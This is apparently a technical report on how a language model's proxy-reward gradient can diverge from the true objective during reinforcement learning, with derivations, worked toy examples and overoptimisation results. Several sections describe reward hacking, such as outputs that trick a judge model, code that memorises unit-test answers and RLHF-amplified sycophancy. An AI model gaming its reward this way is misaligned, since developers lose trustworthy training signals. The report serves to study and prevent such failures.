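# Gradient misalignment between proxy rewards and true objectives in language-model reinforcement learning

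## Training a language model on a proxy reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a modern language model. The model answers a set of prompts, a scoring rule assigns each answer a score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is nearly always a proxy for what developers want. They may want a valid proof but can compute only whether its last line matches an answer key, or want a sound medical note but can compute only the grade another model gives it. Gradient misalignment is a difference in direction between the weight change that raises the proxy score fastest and the one that would advance the intended goal fastest.

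### Policy, reward and advantage

A *prompt* $x$ is the text that goes into the model and an *output* $y$ is the text that comes back. The model generates an output one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole output, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This distribution over outputs is the *policy*. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number attached to an output, and the *expected reward* is its average over training prompts and over the outputs that the policy generates for them:

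$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The *advantage* of an output is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt under the current policy. An output with a reward of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.3 on a prompt where the model averages 0.3, but −0.3 on a prompt where it averages 0.9.

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises expected reward fastest. For one fixed prompt, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$, and the weights appear only in the probabilities. Since $\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$,

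$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The estimate doesn't require the reward's derivative, so the reward can come from a test that returns 0 or 1 as well as from a neural network.

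Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every reward leaves this average unchanged because probabilities sum to one: $\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$. With the average reward as baseline, the *policy gradient* becomes $\nabla J=\mathbb{E}[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, where $A$ is the advantage. In *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training, Lambert goes through the same derivation token by token and explains that the baseline makes the sampled estimate much less noisy.

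### One update on four outputs

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that needs little compute to get its baseline. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

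Take a group of four in which a checker passes only the first output, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2+3\times0.25^2)/4}\approx0.433$. The first output therefore has advantage $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$ and each of the others $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. (Some code divides by three where this formula divides by four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-optimisation losses, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) The update moves the weights along

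$$\tfrac14\big[\,1.73\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-0.58\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_3)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_4)\big)\big].$$

A toy policy with only these four outputs shows the effect on probabilities. Each output starts at probability 0.25 and has its own adjustable logit, with probability proportional to the exponential of the logit. A step of size 1 adds 0.433 to the first logit and subtracts 0.144 from each of the others. After renormalising, the first output has probability 0.373 and the others 0.209 each, so expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.373.

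In a real network all outputs share the same weights, so raising one output's probability also raises the probability of similar outputs. GRPO also limits its steps with a clipping rule from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction, typically by 10 to 20 per cent, that token stops contributing to the gradient. The clipped expression is a *surrogate loss*, not a proxy reward, and it makes steps safer for whatever reward the developer supplies.

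GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a lone success in a group of 64 an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 0.98 if only the mean were subtracted. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this biases training towards prompts on which the outputs vary little in correctness. It also describes a proposal to drop the division, which would put less weight on hard prompts with a few correct answers. Because of the division, a GRPO step across many prompts is not exactly the gradient of expected reward, even when the reward is flawless.

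### The KL penalty and the exponential tilt

With nothing to hold it back, maximising expected reward ends with all the probability on the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen under a perfect reward too. The usual remedy is a penalty on distance from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours outputs that were unlikely under the reference. The penalised objective is

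$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large $\beta$ means a weak penalty and so more optimisation pressure. Many papers use $\beta$ the other way round. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses it as the weight of the penalty.

This objective has an exact optimum. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

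Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\frac1\beta\log Z-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. The optimum is therefore the *exponential tilt* $\pi_\beta$, which multiplies each probability in the reference policy by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, suppose that outputs with reward 1 have a total probability of 1 per cent under the reference policy and all other outputs have reward 0. The tilt raises the total probability of the reward-1 outputs to 6.9 per cent at $\beta=2$, 60 per cent at $\beta=5$ and 99.6 per cent at $\beta=10$.

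Much of the theory assumes that the trained model matches the tilted distribution. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call this a simplifying assumption in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, and real training departs from it. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution. Training code also has to estimate the penalty's divergence from samples, because summing over all possible outputs is infeasible. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that only one of the four configurations they examined gives an unbiased gradient. GRPO's configuration gives a biased one, although training with it stayed stable in their runs. In another configuration, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so the penalty does not restrain the model.

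Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out which policy GRPO would settle on without clipping. It reweights the reference policy differently from the exponential tilt, but removing the division by the standard deviation and correcting the penalty recovers the tilt. At a penalty weight of 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, they note that the final policy may depend mostly on the reward and hardly on the reference policy. Results about exponential tilts are therefore best read as results about an idealised end point.

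### Why the true reward is missing, and what takes its place

The *true reward* is the score that would capture the intended goal, and the *true objective* is its expected value under the policy. Developers seldom train on the true reward, partly because it is expensive to obtain. Dandapanthula and colleagues give the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a brief. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each, so a single pass through the questions requires about 9.2 million scores.

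Even with unlimited money, the true objective would be hard to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that properties such as truthfulness and safety resist simple algorithmic definition. People also disagree about these properties. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from earlier work on human feedback, in which annotators agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time and with researchers 63 and 77 per cent of the time. Experiments that report a "true" reward therefore use a trusted stand-in for it.

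In practice, the model trains on a *proxy reward*. The oldest kind in common use for language models is the learned reward model. Annotators pick the better of two outputs, and a network learns to assign each output $y$ a score $r(y)$ such that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))})$. Training the language model on this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If annotators tended to approve of an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, the network can learn to reward those features regardless of content, as Wang and colleagues describe.

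A judge model is a language model that grades outputs, often against a written rubric. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a judge that agrees with experts on typical outputs but grades a few rare ones far too highly. Experts who check a random sample will probably not see any of the rare outputs. But by the arithmetic above, if the judge scores a bad 1 per cent of outputs one point above all the others, those outputs would make up 60 per cent of the tilted policy at $\beta=5$. Overoptimisation (proxy reward still rising while true reward falls) can therefore start from a judge that looked accurate.

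For mathematics, the usual proxy is an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. The checker in Shah and colleagues' experiments reads the boxed answer and returns 1 if it matches. A solution with faulty reasoning therefore gets full reward if its final answer is correct. Lambert calls rewards of this type ground truth, and says this is why practitioners often weaken or drop the KL penalty when they use them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, count them as imperfect proxies because checkers usually ignore intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer. A checker with a reliable parser comes close to the true reward if only the final answer matters, but not if the developer wants sound reasoning.

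Unit tests do the same job for code by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a function that just stores the expected results for those inputs passes every test but is useless on any others.

Lastly, a process reward model can score each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, normalising the scores across the group and giving each token an advantage equal to the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. This rule rewards longer solutions. If every step scores half a standard deviation above average, the first token has advantage 2 in a four-step solution and 4 in an eight-step solution, even if the extra steps only restate the earlier ones.

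### Outcome rewards and dense rewards

An *outcome reward* is one score for a whole output, usually based on whether the final answer is correct. A *dense reward* gives more detailed information, such as a score for each step or the fraction of unit tests passed instead of a single pass or fail.

Developers want dense rewards partly to assign credit to individual steps. Under an outcome reward, every token in an output receives the same advantage, so in the group of four above, a failed solution with two good steps and a fatal third gets −0.58 on every token. If a process reward model instead gives the three steps normalised scores of +1, +1 and −2, the summing rule gives their tokens advantages of 0, −1 and −2 respectively. The rule is crude, since it still lowers the probability of the good second step, but it penalises the faulty third step most.

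The other reason to train on a proxy is that success can be rare. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 64 contains no success about 53 per cent of the time. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, this rises to 94 per cent. A graded score could still rank the failures and so give the update a direction, but each additional score is another place where the proxy can be wrong.

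Shang and colleagues state the premise of training on a proxy reward: if the proxy is good, raising its expected value should also raise the expected true reward. The toy policy's update used only the proxy rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, so its effect on the true objective depends on how the true rewards differ from these. Suppose the second output was also correct but the checker misread its answer, so that the true rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The update then raises the true objective from 0.5 to 0.582, whereas a step of equal size on the true rewards would have raised it to 0.622. Suppose instead that the first output was a lucky guess and only the second was sound, so that the true rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0. The expected proxy reward still rises to 0.373, but the true objective falls from 0.25 to 0.209. A training log that records only proxy reward looks the same in both cases. For small steps, the cases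 differ in gradient alignment, the inner product of the proxy's gradient with the true objective's gradient, which cannot be computed directly without the true reward.

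## What gradient misalignment is and how it is measured

Let $J_P(\theta)$ be expected proxy reward and $J_T(\theta)$ the true objective, with gradients $g_P$ and $g_T$ at the current weights. A training step on the proxy moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta g_P$, where $\eta$ is the step size. A Taylor expansion gives the effect on the true objective:

$$J_T(\theta+\eta g_P)=J_T(\theta)+\eta\,\langle g_P,g_T\rangle+O(\eta^2).$$

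The inner product $\langle g_P,g_T\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the products. If it is positive, a small enough proxy step raises the true objective; if it is negative, a small enough proxy step lowers it. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_P,g_T)=\frac{\langle g_P,g_T\rangle}{\|g_P\|\,\|g_T\|}.$$

To first order, a step of length $c$ along $g_P$ changes the true objective by $c\,\|g_T\|\cos(g_P,g_T)$, and the largest gain possible from a step of that length is $c\,\|g_T\|$. A positive cosine is therefore the fraction of that maximum gain the proxy step achieves. In the two four-output cases at the end of the previous section, the cosine is 0.58 when the checker misreads a second correct answer and −0.33 when it passes a lucky guess and fails the sound solution.

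Some differences between the proxy and true rewards cause no misalignment. Suppose $r_P(x,y)=a\,r_T(x,y)+b(x)$ with $a>0$. The term $b(x)$ is the same for every output to a prompt, so it drops out of the gradient as a baseline does, leaving $g_P=a\,g_T$ and a cosine of 1. For example, a judge can mark out of ten instead of out of one, or be equally harsh on every answer to a particular prompt, without changing the gradient's direction. A scale $a(x)$ that varies between prompts can cause misalignment, because it changes how much each prompt contributes to the gradient.

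### Two ways to take a small step

For the exponential tilt, the first-order effect has a simple form. Since $\log\pi_\beta(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\beta r_P(y)-\log Z$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is the average proxy reward under $\pi_\beta$, each output's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its proxy advantage $A_P(y)$. Hence

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r_T]=\sum_y\pi_\beta(y)\,A_P(y)\,r_T(y)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r_P,r_T).$$

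True reward rises along the tilt exactly when the two rewards covary positively under the current policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this relation to study answers that endorse a user's false belief. It also gives an exact formula for the total change at any $\beta$, $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r_T,e^{\beta r_P})/Z$, which still holds if $r_T$ is replaced by any other property of the output. If sycophancy is treated as a yes-or-no property and $\beta$ is small, sycophancy grows when the reward model scores agreement higher, on average, than correction.

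The same covariance appears for single tokens in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies a reward for each token, equal to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Tilting one token's distribution slightly towards this signal brings the student closer to the teacher at a rate equal to the signal's variance. If the rest of the output still follows the old policy, expected final reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the signal and the final reward expected after each possible token. When this covariance is negative, the tilt makes the student worse at the task even though it brings the student closer to the teacher.

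Now take plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy with one free logit per output. The derivative of expected reward with respect to an output's logit is $\pi(y)A(y)$, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) derive in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Multiplying the two gradients logit by logit gives

$$\langle g_P,g_T\rangle=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\,A_P(y)\,A_T(y),$$

whereas the covariance is $\sum_y\pi(y)\,A_P(y)\,A_T(y)$. The formulas differ only in the power of $\pi$. An output with probability 0.6 counts three times as much as one with probability 0.2 in the covariance, but nine times as much in the inner product. If all outputs are equally likely, as in the earlier toy policy, the signs always agree. Otherwise they need not.

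Both are first-order effects of a step on the same proxy, but they use different measures of the step's size. Plain gradient ascent measures distance in the logits, whereas *natural* policy gradient measures how much the output distribution changes, and multiplies the plain gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For softmax policies, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the natural step coincides with multiplicative weights, an older algorithm from online learning. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes out the update, which multiplies each old probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times the action's expected return and then renormalises. With one reward per output, this is the exponential tilt with $\beta=\eta$ and the current policy as reference.

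### A lenient checker and three outputs

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. A lenient checker accepts a and b, but only b is right.

| Output | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| b | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The covariance is $0.6(-0.04)+0.2(0.16)+0.2(0.16)=+0.04$. The inner product is $0.36(-0.04)+0.04(0.16)+0.04(0.16)=-0.0016$. Both gradients have squared length 0.0416, so the cosine is about −0.04.

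The tilt raises the probability of b to 0.229 at $\beta=1$, and the probability approaches 0.25 as $\beta$ grows. Training the model to imitate only the accepted answers raises it directly to 0.25. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the gain from such filtering is the covariance divided by the proxy's acceptance rate, here $0.04/0.8=0.05$.

The plain gradient lowers b's probability even though b has a positive proxy advantage. A step of size 1 adds 0.12 to a's logit and 0.04 to b's, and subtracts 0.16 from c's. b's probability falls because its logit gradient is below the average under the policy, which is 0.048. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives the rate of change for policies of this kind as b's probability times the gap between its logit gradient and that average. Here the rate is $0.2\times(0.04-0.048)=-0.0016$, which equals the inner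 product. The full step raises expected proxy reward from 0.8 to 0.838 and lowers b's probability from 0.2 to 0.197.

That loss is tiny, but it doesn't reverse. Answers a and b have the same advantage, so the tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and keeps their ratio at three to one. The plain gradient moves a's logit faster because a is more common, so the ratio widens with every step. With exact gradients and very small steps, b is down to about 0.15 when expected proxy reward reaches 0.95, compared with 0.24 under the tilt.

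### The argument from correlation

A developer scores a sample of outputs with both the proxy and a trusted grader, finds that the scores correlate, and concludes that training on the proxy will help. This conclusion follows from the covariance identity if the step is small, training reweights each output according to its own score alone (as the tilt does), and the correlation holds under the policy now in training and among outputs to the same prompt.

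How small is small? For softmax policies with free logits and rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues bound the curvature of expected reward. Their bound puts the error of the first-order estimate at no more than $\tfrac54\eta^2\|g_P\|^2$, so the true objective is sure to rise whenever

$$\eta<\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{\langle g_P,g_T\rangle}{\|g_P\|^2}.$$

In the misread-answer case, this condition allows steps up to 0.53. It is conservative, since the update in the previous section was a step of about 2.3 in these units and still raised the true objective. But neural networks don't come with such a constant, and a training run takes hundreds of steps, each with a new inner product.

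Real training most clearly violates the premise of independent reweighting. The lenient checker already breaks the argument with an ordinary softmax, and shared weights add a further effect. In the linear model that Shang and colleagues analyse, each output has a feature vector. Its logit grows by its probability times its advantage, scaled by the squared length of that vector, plus the probability times advantage of every other output, weighted by the similarity of their features. Suppose that b and c in the example have unit feature vectors with inner product 0.5, while a is unrelated to both. Pushing c down then also lowers b, and the cosine falls from −0.04 to −0.43. If b resembles a instead, the push on a moves b in the same direction, and the cosine becomes +0.17. The probabilities, the rewards and the covariance of +0.04 are the same throughout.

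For a general network the inner product is

$$\langle g_P,g_T\rangle=\sum_{y,z}\pi(y)A_P(y)\;K(y,z)\;\pi(z)A_T(z),\qquad K(y,z)=\langle\nabla\log\pi(y),\nabla\log\pi(z)\rangle,$$

and the kernel $K$ depends on the network, not on the rewards. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026) arrives at the same structure in a quite different field. Its guarantee that a proxy step reduces the intended privacy risk rests on an assumed lower bound for a product of this form. An extreme case appears in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), on the training of agents. If the gradients of all sampled outputs point in similar directions and the failures have sufficiently longer gradients than the successes, every sampled output loses probability, including the successful ones.

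The optimiser also departs from the idealised step. It is usually Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the quantity to examine is strictly the inner product of $g_T$ with the actual weight change. Some indirect evidence suggests that this matters. Theory predicts the change in a policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability) from the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared that prediction with training runs and found generally small rank correlations. It also notes that the derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. The formula for the reward covariance is exact for the tilt, but that is no reason to expect it to be a much better guide.

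Because the policy changes during training, a correlation measured beforehand can be badly out of date within a hundred steps. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trained a model to propose research experiments, using a second model's predictions of the results as the reward. The paper compares predicted advantages with real ones for groups of four proposals that were then run. With a fixed predictor, the cosine between them fell from 0.69 at step 16 to −0.42 at step 128. With a predictor recalibrated on fresh runs, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.71. A cosine between advantages leaves out the kernel $K$, so even the higher values don't establish that the gradients agreed.

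The last premise is easy to overlook because pooling outputs from many prompts can produce a high correlation even when the proxy favours wrong answers within each prompt. Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 10 per cent of the time. The proxy gives right and wrong answers 0.8 and 0.9 respectively on the easy prompt, and 0.1 and 0.2 on the hard one. Across the pooled outputs, the correlation between proxy and true reward is +0.74, because the proxy scores are higher on the easy prompt, where more answers are right. Within each prompt, the covariance is −0.009. Training compares outputs to the same prompt, so a small tilt towards higher proxy reward lowers accuracy on both. The condition that Shapira and colleagues prove sufficient for a rise at small $\beta$ uses the average of the within-prompt covariances. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently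 Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also average over prompts when they track the correlation between proxy and expert advantages.

### Noise, surrogate losses, prompt weights and reward hacking

Sampling noise is the most common of several other things that can make an update look as if it points the wrong way. A batch gives only an estimate of $g_P$, which may be poor. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, a study of simulated robots, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared a reference gradient computed from ten million state-action pairs with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the number a typical update used. The cosines were low, and sometimes zero or negative, yet the robots kept improving. Both gradients were for the same reward, so a larger batch would have brought the estimates closer to the reference. Larger batches can't align $g_P$ with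 $g_T$ when the two rewards favor different changes to the policy.

Noise makes misalignment harder to measure. If independent noise in each estimate has three times the squared length of the signal, a true cosine of 0.8 appears as roughly 0.2. A measured cosine near zero may therefore mean that the gradients are unrelated or that there were too few samples. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), which runs gradient tests of this sort on language models, reports a cosine of 0.03 ± 0.16 for one dense reward, an interval that includes modestly positive and modestly negative values.

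A surrogate loss can also diverge from the reward it stands for. PPO and related methods train a new policy $\pi$ on samples from an earlier policy $\mu$, weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for language models, the change in expected reward exactly equals a surrogate term, which adds up the tokens' separate effects, minus an error term that comes from their interaction. The surrogate term and the true change have the same value and gradient at $\pi=\mu$, but they diverge as $\pi$ moves away from $\mu$. For example, suppose a two-token output earns reward 1 only if both tokens are right, and the chance of each being right rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11, but the surrogate term is $0.25\times(0.2+0.2)=0.10$.

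The discrepancy is trivial for outputs of two tokens, but for outputs of thousands, the known bounds on it are too loose to guarantee much. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) evaluate the classical bound on the error for outputs of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most $10^{-4}$ per token. The bound is 1,677, even though the reward cannot exceed 1. Their own best bound at the same setting is 8.2, or 4.1 with a more direct measure of divergence, which is still larger than any possible gain. These are worst cases, so they don't imply that errors of this size occur. Li and colleagues also point out that $\pi$ and $\mu$ differ even before the first update, because the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients round numbers differently.

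Clipping is meant to keep $\pi$ close to $\mu$, but it uses the sampled token's probability ratio, which is a noisy measure of how far the distribution has moved. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token going from probability 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers the clip, though hardly any probability has moved. A token going from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is within a clip range of 20 per cent, so it isn't clipped.

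Ilyas and colleagues saw the consequences of this drift in their robots. Early in training, directions that raised the surrogate also raised the reward. Later, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward, and for PPO this remained true even with far more samples than usual. They call the reward "true" and the surrogate a possibly inaccurate proxy for it. These terms could be confused with the subject of this report, but the robots trained on the same reward that the study evaluated, so the experiment had no proxy reward. Smaller steps and fresher samples can reduce the mismatch between surrogate and reward, but they don't correct a checker that accepts wrong answers.

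Changing how prompts are weighted is a subtler case, because it alters the direction of the update even when the reward is flawless. Let $p$ be the probability of success on a prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows $\nabla p$, while maximum likelihood follows $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$. The two gradients point the same way on a single prompt, but across prompts the factor $1/p$ gives far more weight to the hard ones. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) connects the two methods with a family of objectives that weight each prompt by $p^{-\gamma}$, with a cutoff that depends on the number of samples. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and $\gamma=1$ gives maximum likelihood.

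Suppose two prompts have success rates of 0.5 and 0.01, each controlled by its own logit. Leaving out the factor of 1/2 from averaging, the gradient of average success is (0.25, 0.0099) and the gradient of average log success is (0.5, 0.99). Their cosine is 0.49. Taking the logarithm multiplies each prompt's gradient by a positive weight, which can't make the inner product negative unless the prompts interfere. They can interfere if they share a parameter. Suppose that raising this parameter increases success on the easy prompt at a rate of 0.03 and reduces it on the hard prompt at a rate of 0.01. Raising it then increases average success but lowers average log success, because the two logarithms change at rates of +0.06 and −1.

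Whether that counts as misalignment depends on the developer's goal. Zheng treats the prompts' gradients as orthogonal and derives the first-order gain in a chosen metric per unit of step length. His formula implies that the best weight for a prompt is proportional to the metric's slope at that prompt's success rate. If the goal is average success, all prompts should count equally. If the goal is at least one success in eight attempts, the slope is $8(1-p)^7$, about 0.06 for the easy prompt and 7.5 for the hard one. The ordinary gradient then has a cosine of 0.25 with the goal's gradient, and the logarithmic one has a cosine of 0.97. Comparing the gradients one prompt at a time distinguishes reweighting from a faulty reward, because reweighting alone leaves every cosine at 1.

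Reward hacking is an outcome of training, which Shang and colleagues describe as the case where maximising the proxy results in poor true performance. The gradient at any one moment does not determine whether that will happen. With the lenient checker, the covariance stays positive throughout the tilt, so true reward never falls, but training still ends with a perfect proxy score and a 75 per cent chance of a wrong answer. Training can also start misaligned and end well. If the checker gives the wrong answer a score of 0.98 instead of 1 and everything else stays the same, the inner product at the start is still negative, about −0.0007, and the first plain gradient steps still lower the probability of b, the right answer. But b is now the only output with the highest proxy reward, and Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to such an output,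 though possibly slowly. The probability of b therefore eventually climbs towards 1.

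## Why a proxy that agrees at first can fail later

The proxy and true gradients can also start aligned and become misaligned during training, even though the scoring rule stays the same. Both are averages over the current policy's outputs, and training changes the policy. Alignment therefore depends on the policy as well as the proxy, and an output too rare to affect either gradient at the start may dominate both later.

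### An exploit with a probability of one in a thousand

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. An ordinary answer has probability 0.899, and its proxy and true rewards are both 0. A good answer has probability 0.1, and both rewards are 1. An exploit, such as text that tricks a judge model into giving its highest grade, has probability 0.001, a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.95. A developer who grades 100 sampled answers has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no exploit, in which case the two rewards agree on every answer in the sample.

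The exponential tilt changes the policy as follows.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.09 |
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.231 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.22 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.437 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.17 |
| 2.84 | 0.309 | 0.590 | 0.101 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.585 | 0.319 | 1.22 | 0.27 | −0.38 |
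| 5 | 0.024 | 0.393 | 0.583 | 1.56 | −0.19 | −0.48 |

Proxy reward rises steadily down the table. True reward peaks at 0.49 and then falls. It returns to zero at β ≈ 4.6, where the exploit becomes as likely as the good answer, and is negative after that. The covariance is the rate at which true reward changes with β, so it passes through zero at the peak of true reward.

Writing the covariance as a sum over pairs of answers shows why its sign changes. Each pair contributes the product of its two probabilities, its difference in proxy reward and its difference in true reward:

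$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_P,r_T)=\pi_{\text{ord}}\,\pi_{\text{good}}-2\,\pi_{\text{ord}}\,\pi_{\text{exp}}-2\,\pi_{\text{good}}\,\pi_{\text{exp}}.$$

The proxy correctly ranks good answers above ordinary ones but wrongly ranks the exploit above both. At the start, the term for good versus ordinary answers is 0.0899, and the two terms involving the exploit total 0.002. At β = 2.84, the good-versus-ordinary term is 0.182, and the exploit terms total the same amount. Training makes the exploit more common, and it also removes the ordinary answers, which are needed for the only comparison the proxy gets right.

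How high true reward climbs before it falls depends on the update rule. Plain gradient ascent favours common answers, and here the good answer starts a hundred times as common as the exploit. With one free logit per answer, exact gradients and very small steps, expected true reward passes 0.99 before the exploit starts to take over. Training still ends at the exploit, because it has the highest proxy reward.

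### Overoptimisation curves

Along the tilt, the peak is 1.2 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, and β = 5 is 4.2 nats away (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms). A developer who knew where the peak was could stop there. The best-known attempt to predict it is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It used models from the GPT-3 family, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use its design.

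Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and 90,000 of them were used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then optimised each proxy through either PPO with no KL penalty or best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

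The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and coefficients $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d=a/2b$ for the best-of-*n* formula and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near the origin because its slope becomes infinite there.

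Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

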